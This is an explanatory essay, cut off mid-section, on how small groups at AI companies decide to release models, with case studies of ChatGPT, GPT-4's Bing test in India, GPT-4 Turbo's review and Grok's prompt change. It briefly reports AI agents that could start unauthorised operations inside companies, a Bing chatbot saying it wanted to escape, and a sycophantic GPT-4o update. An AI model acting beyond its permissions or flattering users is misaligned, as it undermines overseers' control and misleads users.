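# How small groups decide whether to release powerful AI, and how to improve those decisions

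## The release decision and the conditions in which it is made

A release decision is an AI company's choice whether to make a new model available outside the company, restrict it to certain users or hold it back. These models are large general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and a model that helps office workers write software may also help criminals write cyberattacks. Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. The company gave the model to a few partners for defensive work and did not offer it for general sale.

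AI companies decide whether to release a model largely by their own rules. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that in aviation a government agency sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, whereas AI developers set their own limits and apply them in different ways. They set these limits in safety frameworks, which are published policies on which risks a company tests for and how it responds to the results. Most frameworks contain thresholds, which are levels of capability or risk that trigger a required response. A handful of people usually still have to read the test results, judge whether the model has crossed a threshold and decide whether to release it.

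### Where a company can still stop

Launch is the most visible of several points at which a company can decide to stop, and these points differ in how much the company can undo later if it goes ahead.

A company that stops before a large training run loses money and time but very little else, and it can start the run a week later if it changes its mind. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried out safeguards on smaller ones. A model can also be dangerous during training, because it may already run code and use tools. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the company's "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development,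 whatever the plans for release.

The next stage is internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff use the model for real work at this stage, often with fewer safeguards than a customer version would have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes internal systems that can read a company's private code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Some companies also keep "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request.

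A company can quickly switch off internal access to a model, but it can't as easily undo what the model has already done, such as writing code, producing training data and steering experiments. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as upstream of external deployment because companies use today's internal model to build the one they will sell. The effects can also spread outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to one model and later restored it, but that outsiders had already copied one of the model's results, which had become public.

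Limited access lets a few outside users work with the model. The company knows who they are and can cut them off. This is often the first step of a staged release, in which the company widens access as evidence comes in. A company can also release different versions of a model to different users. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted.

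In a hosted general release, anyone may use the model, but it stays on computers that the company controls. The company can therefore watch how people use it, tighten the safeguards or withdraw it. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both versions stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government directive. Companies will hesitate to withdraw a model, because users keep the answers they have already saved and customers who have built products on the model can no longer run them as designed. Calling off a launch beforehand is less disruptive, though embarrassing. In September 2026, OpenAI called off a launch planned for the following month, as Rai reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026).

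Publishing a model's weights differs from other kinds of release because the developer cannot get back the copies that others download. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and try to strip out its safeguards. The developer can still stop hosting its own copy and warn people. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, academics and civil society groups, warns in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* that developers will in effect be unable to decommission systems that others build from published weights.

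Decisions at all of these points need care. Releasing open weights requires the most certainty beforehand, because no later correction is possible. But internal deployment comes early, when the company knows least about the model, and it can look more reversible than it is because access is easy to switch off.

### Who takes part, and what they know

Job titles vary, but release decisions usually involve people in much the same roles. The chief executive knows what investors expect and what rivals are about to do, and wants the company to stay ahead without a scandal. The head of research knows how the model was developed and how it compares with the last one, and usually wants people to use it. The head of product has waiting customers, a marketing plan and a launch date, and knows best how a week's delay would hurt the business. The safety team ran the tests, knows which were thin, which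 finished late and which results it doubts, and wants either more time or more safeguards. Everyone involved wants to avoid a disaster. These differences tend to come with the posts, though individuals often depart from them.

Two other bodies are involved but have less daily contact with the model. An advisory group, where one exists, reads the safety team's findings and makes recommendations. The board of directors appoints the chief executive and oversees the company, but most of what it knows comes from papers that managers prepare. OpenAI's framework has both bodies. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. In Anthropic's risk assessments, by contrast, subject experts write up their findings, colleagues comment, and one designated officer makes the final decision on how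 a new model changes the company's view of the risk.

The safety team's knowledge is also the hardest to pass on. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the company's most objective tests, which left staff to rely on noisy trends and on the impressions of colleagues who had used the model. A head of product can understand a score much more easily than a tester's unease about what the score is worth, and a summary for the board is likely to leave that unease out altogether.

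The commercial stakes have grown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as openly diverging over safety measures, and possibly over release timelines, while both prepared to go public. When OpenAI shelved its model in September, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that with anything in safety and alignment "there's a trade-off".

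### Small, informal and pressured

Critics of a release decision tend to treat three complaints as one: too few people made it, they had no proper procedure, and they rushed. All three may be true of the same decision, but each can be true without the others.

A panel of three appeal judges is a small group, but a formal one, because the parties know who will decide, the law existed before the case, the judges give written reasons (including dissents), and a higher court can often overturn their decision. The judges also usually have more than a few days to decide.

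A release procedure can be informal even if it has regular meetings and minutes. For example, a launch committee of forty people might look at slides, raise concerns and agree to meet again, but have no deadline and no power to approve or refuse anything. The product would eventually ship because its team had stopped waiting.

Formal procedures for deciding under pressure are rarer, but OpenAI's rule for alarms during training and testing comes close to being one. When its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the company pages its safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The people on call have very little time, but they don't have to settle what counts as good enough evidence or what happens if they remain unsure, because others settled both questions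 earlier, when there was no emergency.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding ten people to the forty-person committee would not help it reach a decision, and an extra fortnight is little use to a group that has never agreed what it is looking for. If someone is responsible for the decision, a small group may even have an advantage, because everyone can see who that person is.

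### Six features of a formal decision

A release decision is informal when it lacks some or all of six features: a named decider, criteria set beforehand, a minimum review time, independent judgements, a written record and an outside check.

A hypothetical company plans to launch a new coding model on Thursday. On Tuesday afternoon, five people join a call. A tester reports that the model refused most requests for malicious software but complied with 11 out of 200 after the testers reworded them. Somebody remarks that the previous model wasn't much better. The chief executive asks whether anyone sees a reason to stop. Nobody speaks, and the company releases the model on Thursday.

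| Feature | On the Tuesday call | With the feature in place |
|---|---|---|
| Named decider | The launch goes ahead because nobody objects, and afterwards each of the five can point to the other four. | The head of research is the decision owner: the one person with authority to approve the release, who answers for it later. |
| Criteria set beforehand | The group first sees the figure of 11 and then discusses whether 11 is a lot. | A month earlier the company wrote down that more than 4 successes in 200 rules out general release. |
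| Minimum review time | The final results arrived that morning. | No launch may come sooner than ten working days after the final results. |
| Independent judgements | The chief executive's question invites silence, and everyone hears it. | Each of the five sends in a written view before hearing the others. |
| Written record | A calendar entry and a few chat messages remain. | Before launch the decision owner signs two pages on the evidence, the reasons and the objections. |
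| Outside check | Nobody outside the company knows about the 11. | An outside tester repeats the test and reports to the board. |

The company could adopt any one of these six features without the rest, so a decision can be partly informal, as a careful decision with no outside check would be. The limit of 4 in 200 might be wrong, and a group can follow every step and still release something harmful. But the six features give the company a chance to notice the mistake before release and to find out afterwards how it happened.

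The six features also take time, and few people would want all of them for a minor fix. Partnership on AI advises developers to renew their governance for significant updates, such as adding video to a text model or connecting a model to live databases. That seems a reasonable threshold, though someone at the company still has to decide which updates are significant.

### How little outsiders can see

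Outsiders learn a fair amount about a model once it is on sale, because customers complain about it, researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors study it. As Kwon and Casper point out, internal deployment produces none of these signals, so governments and the public depend on what the company discloses.

Little has been written about how companies approve internal use. Stix and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", but they were writing from outside the companies and acknowledged that no public evidence showed how closely companies check their models before using them. A year later, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that far less is known about internal deployment decisions than about external releases. Their main source for this is Stix and colleagues, so the two papers are better read as one observation.

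According to Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, the company had allowed internal use of earlier models as soon as a version looked ready on the tests run during training. For Mythos Preview, it added a 24-hour review before the model could work as an agent in the company's internal tools. A team ran about a dozen sets of tests and compiled a single recommendation, which research leaders reviewed before allowing this use on 24 February 2026. The process therefore had a short minimum review time and some sort of written recommendation, but the account does not identify who made the decision, any result that would have blocked this use, or any outside reviewer at that stage. Anthropic acknowledges that the review was limited and that the most concerning behaviour came to light only later, during monitored internal use. It published the account in April, about six weeks after the decision.

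New laws require companies to disclose more, but mostly to regulators in confidence. Kwon and Casper read the California and New York laws, as of January 2026, as covering internal use and requiring quarterly summaries of its risks. Regulators do not receive the test data behind these summaries and have no independent way to verify them, and neither law defines the "extensive" internal use that brings a company within its terms. California also requires large developers to publish how they review risk assessments when deciding on extensive internal use, but this covers only the general procedure, not particular decisions. In the European Union, a detailed report is due when a company puts a model on the market, but for a purely internal system the main document is the company's general safety framework. A bill before the US Congress would allow enforcement only against systems released outside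 the company.

The broadest outside assessment so far is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small operations of their own without permission, though not ones that would be hard to shut down. The report is valuable evidence about the risk of internal deployment, but it doesn't explain how managers came to approve it. Any of the four companies could also have left the exercise without the public knowing.

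*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a report every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change, with a public summary and a fuller confidential version. Its fifteen example questions cover topics such as what the models can do, how long they work without human direction and which employees have access. None covers who approved the deployment or on what criteria.

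## How some AI release decisions were actually made

Insiders have described only a handful of release decisions in enough detail for outsiders to follow, mostly in interviews about successful launches or in court disputes. Of the four that stand out, three involve OpenAI: the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, a test of the newer model GPT-4 on users in India that same year, and a disagreement in 2023 over whether a later model needed a safety review. The fourth is a change that someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made to the chatbot Grok in May 2025.

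Much of the evidence about OpenAI comes from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI, accused them of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Former directors and executives testified in Oakland, California, in May 2026. Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* that the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the case. The jury therefore never had to decide whether the witnesses had described OpenAI's decisions accurately.

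### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI started building ChatGPT in early 2022, partly because conversations with people would supply the constant feedback its training method needed. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers were lukewarm because they weren't sure what to talk to it about. The company turned to chatbots for particular professions, but found it lacked the data to train them and returned to the general one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, admitted he had doubted it would work.

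Some weeks before ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's executive team spent a whole meeting on whether to release it. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described the meeting a year later in a CNBC interview, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch, Dev Day* summarises. People were unsure whether the release was right or worth their time. OpenAI was short of computer chips and saw itself as a maker of tools for developers and businesses. Altman favoured "just trying it" because he thought there was something important and personal about conversing with a model in text. It is unclear whether the group voted or Altman made the decision himself.

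Altman publicly announced ChatGPT ten days after the decision to ship it, according to *Inside ChatGPT*, Rachitsky's podcast interview with Nick Turley, the product's head. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, had already been available for months, so much of what was new was the chat window.

On OpenAI's own podcast (2025), Turley and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, recalled the final days before the release. The holidays were coming, which Turley called a natural "forcing function". The host remembered a habit of assuming that anything not released by a certain point in November would slip to February. The team left out a feature for saving past conversations. Turley said there was always the question of whether two more weeks would produce a better model.

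On the last night before the launch, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, asked the model ten hard questions. Chen recalled that Sutskever got acceptable answers "maybe only on five of them", and said the launch was still undecided at that point. At about the same time, the team was renaming the product, until then called "Chat with GPT-3.5".

The doubts that these participants recalled, including those raised by the model's mixed results on the ten questions, were about usefulness rather than safety. They wondered whether the answers were good enough, whether the public would respond and whether the product deserved scarce chips. None of them described an argument about what harm ChatGPT might do, though they may have had one and left it out because it made a less interesting story. The company also had some reason to be relaxed about harm, because it had watched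 developers use the same model for months.

More than a million people tried ChatGPT within five days of its launch. OpenAI ran out of chips and database connections, and the site kept going down. Altman told staff at the Christmas party that the excitement would fade. No minutes or memo explaining why OpenAI launched ChatGPT appear to be public.

Several of the company's directors had no warning. Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial that Helen Toner, then a director, testified to having found out from screenshots on Twitter. A Business Insider report quoted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different account, in which Toner first heard when an employee asked another director whether the board was aware. The two accounts may describe the same few hours, and in both, nobody from management had told Toner.

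Two other former directors supported the main point. Tasha McCauley testified about Altman's failure to inform the board of the decision, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reported that Shivon Zilis said the board had "voiced extreme concern" about a launch without any communication.

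Three of the board's directors, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, did know about the launch, though. The directors who say they heard nothing worked elsewhere, and their job was to oversee the people who knew. Toner told the court that she was not surprised, because management often kept information from the board.

Toner had given much the same account on a podcast two years before the trial, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). At the time, two newer directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, published a reply to Toner and McCauley's wider criticisms. They cited a law firm's review, which rejected the idea that any safety concern had made it necessary to replace Altman when the board fired him in 2023. Their reply has little bearing on who knew of the ChatGPT launch.

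### GPT-4 in India, 2022

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company kept testing and adjusting it for months afterwards. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, wanted the model for its search engine, Bing. The two companies had a joint safety board meant to review systems before release.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz of *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India before that review (their findings are summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*). OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead without clearance, and the users did not know which model they were using. Altman did not mention the test at an OpenAI board meeting, and McCauley heard about it informally afterwards.

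In this account, OpenAI appears to have advised against the test, yet some of its leaders appear not to have known it was happening. Both could be true if OpenAI's staff gave their advice and assumed that Microsoft had taken it. But then Altman may have said nothing at the meeting because he did not know either. The criticism of Altman depends on who at OpenAI knew what that day, which is unclear from the summary.

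Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, supported the central claim under oath, testifying that GPT-4 reached Indian users through Bing before the safety board's review. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also reported this. Musk's lawyers called her as a witness, according to Piedmont Exedra. The finer details, including OpenAI's advice and the conversation after the board meeting, come from the magazine's reporting.

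Microsoft had at least a chance to learn about its chatbot's problems in India before the new Bing launched in February 2023. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported after the launch that the company had been testing a chatbot called "Sidney" there in November 2022, and that similar problems had already appeared. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* adds Indonesia as a second test market. The country, year and product match those of the test that skipped review, but these reports do not establish that it was the same test.

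OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. Microsoft launched anyway, and the chatbot then produced messages saying that it loved Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft responded by limiting conversations to five turns. It had not at first disclosed the Indian test or its findings, which Semafor criticised as a breach of Microsoft's own principle of transparency.

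If the reporting is right, the joint board had a weakness that better tests would not have fixed. The two companies had agreed to get the board's approval before a release, but Microsoft wanted the product and, because it ran Bing, could switch the model on by itself.

### The model that supposedly needed no review, 2023

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer when the company was preparing another model. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*, which covers the trial, cites *The New Yorker* in identifying the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4. By then, OpenAI's procedure was to send new models to a deployment safety board, probably the same one Microsoft had bypassed in India.

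In a video deposition shown in court on 6 May 2026, Murati described a conversation with Altman about that review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Altman said the legal department had determined that the model did not need to go through the safety board. Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that Kwon and Altman "were not saying the same thing", in substance. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

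When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, Murati answered "no". By her account, the statement was false, but her answer does not establish that Altman knew it was false. She called the difference between the two men "misalignment", which would also fit a misunderstanding about what the lawyers had said. Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, cautiously wrote that Altman had "incorrectly" told Murati of an exemption.

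Altman took the stand six days after the court saw the deposition. He disagreed with the testimony that depicted him as dishonest, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. Under cross-examination he said that he typically told the truth but had occasionally lied, according to Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony* (2026). Neither article includes a reply from him about the safety board or the conversation with Murati.

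Murati is a good witness on this point because the account is first-hand and specific, and Kwon could contradict it. But Murati now runs a rival company and so isn't neutral. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, also argues that the trial exhibits mostly confuse Murati's own story about Altman's firing. However, Murati had supported Altman's return as chief executive, and told the court that the complaint against him was about management and not safety. Someone trying to portray OpenAI as reckless would probably have described the complaint differently.

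The model got its review because Murati, a senior executive, doubted what the chief executive had said and asked a colleague. Nothing in the testimony suggests that a rule required her to ask. If a busier or more trusting person had held her post, the company might have released the model on the basis of a legal opinion that, by her account, nobody had given. It is unclear how much the review achieved. Toner told the court that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", and that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety.

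### Grok's instructions, May 2025

On 14 May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Grok replies publicly on the social network X, so thousands of people could see these answers within hours.

xAI explained the next day that somebody had altered Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company put the change at about 3.15 a.m. Pacific time. It said that the new text directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, that the change was unauthorised, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompts. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say who had made the change or why.

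xAI is the only source for most of this, and blaming one unnamed employee is convenient for a company. But the explanation is also embarrassing. xAI had a review process, and one person could evidently skip it and change what a chatbot told the public. This was also the second such episode that year. In February an xAI executive had blamed an employee for adding an instruction, without asking, to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

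Changing a prompt is a much smaller decision than launching a new model, and a full review of every change would be excessive. But this change reached every user of the public Grok account at once, without retraining and apparently without review by a second person. Companies that use their release procedures only for new models can miss changes like this.

### Scoring the four decisions

The table compares the four cases on the six features of a formal decision. "Not known" means that no public account settles the point.

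| Feature | ChatGPT launch | GPT-4 test in India | GPT-4 Turbo | Grok prompt change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named decider | Not known. Altman argued for release, but it is unclear who approved it. | Not known. Microsoft went ahead, but reports name no individual. | Not known. The safety board reviewed the model, but it is unclear who had the final say. | No. xAI did not name the person who made the change. |
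| Criteria set beforehand | No sign of any. Nobody recalls a pass mark for Sutskever's ten questions. | Not known. | Not known. Executives gave different answers on whether the model even needed review. | Not known. |
| Minimum review time | No. OpenAI launched about ten days after deciding to ship. | No. The test began before the review. | Not known. | No. The change skipped review. |
| Independent judgements | Partly. Sutskever questioned the model separately, but the executives debated as a group. | Partly. OpenAI reportedly gave its own advice, against the test. | Not known. | No sign of any. |
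| Written record | None public. | None public. | None public. | Partly. xAI could give the time of the change, but not the reasons for it. |
| Outside check | No. Directors from outside the company say they had no notice. | No. Even the companies' own joint board had not cleared it. | No sign of one. The safety board was an internal body. | No. Users noticed afterwards. |

No case has a clear "yes" on any feature, partly because the evidence is limited. OpenAI, for example, may well have minutes of its executive meeting that outsiders have never seen, so a "not known" is not necessarily a failure.

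The evidence points to more specific failures. In India and at xAI, someone bypassed an existing review, and with GPT-4 Turbo someone nearly did. More thorough safety tests would not have fixed any of these three problems. The ChatGPT launch was different because the participants who described it did not mention a required safety review, and the people with the clearest duty to ask questions did not know there was a decision to ask about.

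### How far to trust these accounts

The testimony of Murati, Toner, McCauley, Zilis and Campbell is the best evidence available because witnesses under oath risk prosecution if they lie, and lawyers for the other side can challenge them. But they were describing events several years old in which they had a stake. Toner and McCauley voted to fire Altman and then lost their own seats. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children. The claim that outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT is fairly secure because three of them made it. Murati's account of the conversation with Altman is less secure because it rests mainly on her own testimony.

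Chen, Turley, Lightcap and Brockman were speaking to interviewers and faced no penalty for misremembering. They also knew by then that ChatGPT had been a huge success, and a success makes a better story if it nearly didn't happen. Chen called the ten questions a "very famous story at OpenAI", and stories tend to become neater when colleagues retell them for years, so the figure of five good answers is best read as "about half". But these people had little reason to invent their own doubts, and Brockman admitted to some within two months of the launch.

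*The New Yorker*'s investigation drew on more than a hundred interviews and on internal documents, but readers can't tell which details come from a document and which from one aggrieved former colleague. Until somebody publishes the documents, the details of the India test deserve less confidence than the fact that it took place.

That so much of this evidence concerns OpenAI should not count very heavily against the company. Its board fired the chief executive and took him back within days, leaving several senior people with grievances and a public that wanted to hear them. Musk's lawsuit then let lawyers make them answer questions. ChatGPT's success also made its origins worth retelling. Later episodes, such as the compressed safety testing of GPT-4o in May 2024 and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, have kept attention on the company.

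No comparable insider account of a release decision seems to exist for Google or any Chinese AI company. Anthropic's account of the 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview comes closest, but that review was about deploying the model internally. Anthropic also held back its first Claude chatbot until another company had released something similar, a choice that Toner praised in a 2023 paper. Much less is known about how Anthropic's leaders made that choice than about how OpenAI's leaders made theirs.

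Even for OpenAI, the known cases are a poor sample, because executives who follow a sensible procedure give people little to testify about. The four cases can show some ways release decisions go wrong, but not how often.

### The argument for learning by releasing

Chen and Turley, who helped launch ChatGPT, do not regret releasing it quickly. They defended quick release on OpenAI's podcast, and their argument deserves careful consideration because most AI companies act on some version of it.

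Chen argued that people who build a model get used to what it can do and find it hard to imagine meeting it for the first time. Sutskever's disappointment with half the answers was therefore a poor guide to how the public would feel. There is also no level of ability at which everyone would agree that a model has become useful, so a company that waits for agreement may wait indefinitely. In Chen's view, debating which version people will prefer is no substitute for letting them try it, and each week of delay means a week less feedback. Chen applied this to safety as well, where users' reports have become part of how OpenAI finds problems.

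Turley's contribution was about the size of each decision. OpenAI used to release models the way a manufacturer releases hardware, rarely and expensively, without expecting to change anything later. It now updates them often and withdraws updates that go wrong. Each release therefore matters less, so the company can tolerate more mistakes and learns from them faster.

ChatGPT is strong evidence for this. The early testers were lukewarm, the executives were divided and the chief scientist was unimpressed, but within a week the public response showed that they had all underestimated it. Another month of meetings among the same people would probably not have corrected them. Turley was glad that the team had not taken two more weeks to train a better model. His account also includes some evidence against the claim, because the team had correctly predicted that users would want their past conversations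 saved. ChatGPT launched without that feature, and it was the first thing users asked for.

The argument is weaker when the doubt is about danger. If ChatGPT had flopped, OpenAI would have wasted some computing time and been a little embarrassed. Users also have good reason to tell a company that its product is dull or broken, but a criminal who gets useful help with a cyberattack has no reason to complain, and the victim may never learn that a model was involved. Feedback can also cause the fault, as it did with the 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users. Chen explained that training a model to earn more approval from users can make it sycophantic if the company gets the balance wrong. He also saw the episode as a successful quick correction, because a small group of heavy users noticed the problem and OpenAI responded early. That is fair, but OpenAI could correct the model only because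 it still controlled it.

Insiders who failed to predict that ChatGPT would have a million users in five days probably did not predict everything those users would do. Their poor foresight is a good reason to seek evidence from outside the company, but a weak one for giving everybody access on the same day, since the company could have learned a good deal from the first fifty thousand people. Rachitsky lists the absence of a waiting list among the "accidental decisions" behind ChatGPT.

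Supporters of quick release reasonably reply that small trials can mislead. OpenAI ran one, and its testers gave little hint of what would happen after release. A small trial can just as easily miss a harmful behaviour that appears once in a million conversations. Widening access in steps exposes fewer people to the early mistakes, but some mistakes will still appear only at full scale, and the company needs to be able to roll back the release when they do.

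A public test also needs somebody who reads the feedback and has the authority to act on it. Microsoft had months between the Indian test and the launch of the new Bing, and OpenAI had also warned it. Yet Microsoft limited the length of conversations only after a newspaper columnist encountered the same sort of behaviour and it appeared on the front page of The New York Times. The Decoder concluded that Microsoft knew about the flaws and launched regardless, but complaints from a distant test market may never have reached the people who set the launch date.

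How far the argument holds depends mainly on whether the company can reverse the release. A company can mostly withdraw a hosted chatbot, though less completely than Chen and Turley suggest. Turley recalled that outages had seemed acceptable in a research preview but felt much worse once people loved the product. A deliberate shutdown would have been harder still. Kahn notes that Google reportedly declared an internal "code red" in response to ChatGPT. Shutting ChatGPT down in January would not have ended the competition it had started.

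Internal deployment also fits the argument badly, because the users are the company's own staff, who by Chen's reasoning have grown too used to the model to see it clearly. The argument fails almost completely for published weights. Users' reports may improve the next model, but Chen's philosophy depended on being able to undo a release ("if you need to revert something, that's fine"), and a company cannot take back weights it has published.

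## Choosing who decides and who can stop a release

Outsiders know a good deal about the doubts inside OpenAI before it launched ChatGPT, but they still can't name the person who approved the launch. A company that wants this to be clearer next time has to decide, before any particular model is ready, who may approve a release and who may stop one. These can be different people, and there is a good case that they should be.

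### One owner, a committee, or an owner and several vetoes

If one person decides, staff know whom to brief beforehand and whom to question afterwards, and the company can get an answer in an afternoon. But the decision then depends heavily on that person's judgement, and most of the obvious candidates have a reason to approve a release. The head of safety has less reason to approve a bad one, but may not know the downsides of a delay or care much about them.

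A committee brings more knowledge to the decision than one person would, but each member can more easily assume that a colleague has checked the worrying part. If the committee decides by majority, a biologist who has found a serious danger must persuade several people who can't follow the evidence.

A company can instead keep one owner and give a few other people a veto. Any of them can then stop a release without persuading the others, but they can't release anything on their own. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a rocket launch, in which each station reports in turn and one "no-go" holds the rocket.

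A veto needs written limits on which subjects it covers, how long it lasts and who can lift it. For example, a head of security might be able to hold a release for ten working days over the risk that someone will steal the weights, but have no say over whether the model is pleasant to talk to. Only the board could end the hold sooner.

### What the companies have written down

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The same leadership appoints the group's members and chair and may decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it.

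OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee that can overrule the chief executive. Under *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee, along with the full board, can delay a release until the company has dealt with safety concerns. The chair was Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, and the other members were the head of another technology company, a retired general and a former Sony executive. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was no longer on the committee.

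OpenAI restructured in October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured promises from it. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a loss for the public, the committee now belongs to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and can require the for-profit company to reduce a risk or halt a release. The for-profit company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests, when they decide on safety.

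OpenAI's documents are less clear about which individuals are responsible. *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* (2025) noted that the framework did not identify the advisory group's members, though a spokesperson said who led it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to comply with new laws, assigns responsibility to two legal entities, OpenAI OpCo LLC and OpenAI Ireland Limited. Its passage on acceptable risk states that a model "may be approved" but not by whom, and it refers readers to the 2025 document for more detail.

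That document still describes OpenAI as it was before the restructuring. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version, but none appears to have been published by early December. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a web page from November, describes safeguards from training to deployment but does not replace the framework. Announcements do not always identify who made a decision, either. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September, its head of safety systems explained what was wrong with the model, but CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the decision only to the company.

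Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, requires staff to draft a risk report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about any releases that depend on it. The officer also approves individual release decisions and interprets the policy where it is unclear.

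The policy names the officer's post but not the person who holds it. It also lacks a procedure for disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. This gap matters because each has a veto if both must agree, but the officer is only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevails.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of these decisions afterwards. The Trust is a body of outside trustees that elects some of the directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). The board and the Trust must approve a report only if marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what rivals' models already cause. A company relies on this concept when it argues that holding back would make the world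 little safer.

The Responsible Scaling Officer rules on what counts as a major role, and is also one of the two people the board would be checking. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a research organisation's account of an earlier version of the policy, describes the rule as applying when a decision is "partly" based on marginal risk, which would send many more reports to the board. A chief executive who wanted to avoid the board's vote would prefer the narrower requirement of a major role.

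Google DeepMind has relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for handling dangerous capabilities went to suitable governance bodies, such as DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Safety Compliance Council. The framework did not name the councils' members or specify which council would decide in a given case. Google has since revised the framework and may have changed this arrangement.

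### How many objections should stop a release?

An invented example shows what a company gains and loses by giving people vetoes. Five reviewers examine every proposed release. Each objects to a bad release with probability 0.6 and to a good one with probability 0.1, and none influences the others.

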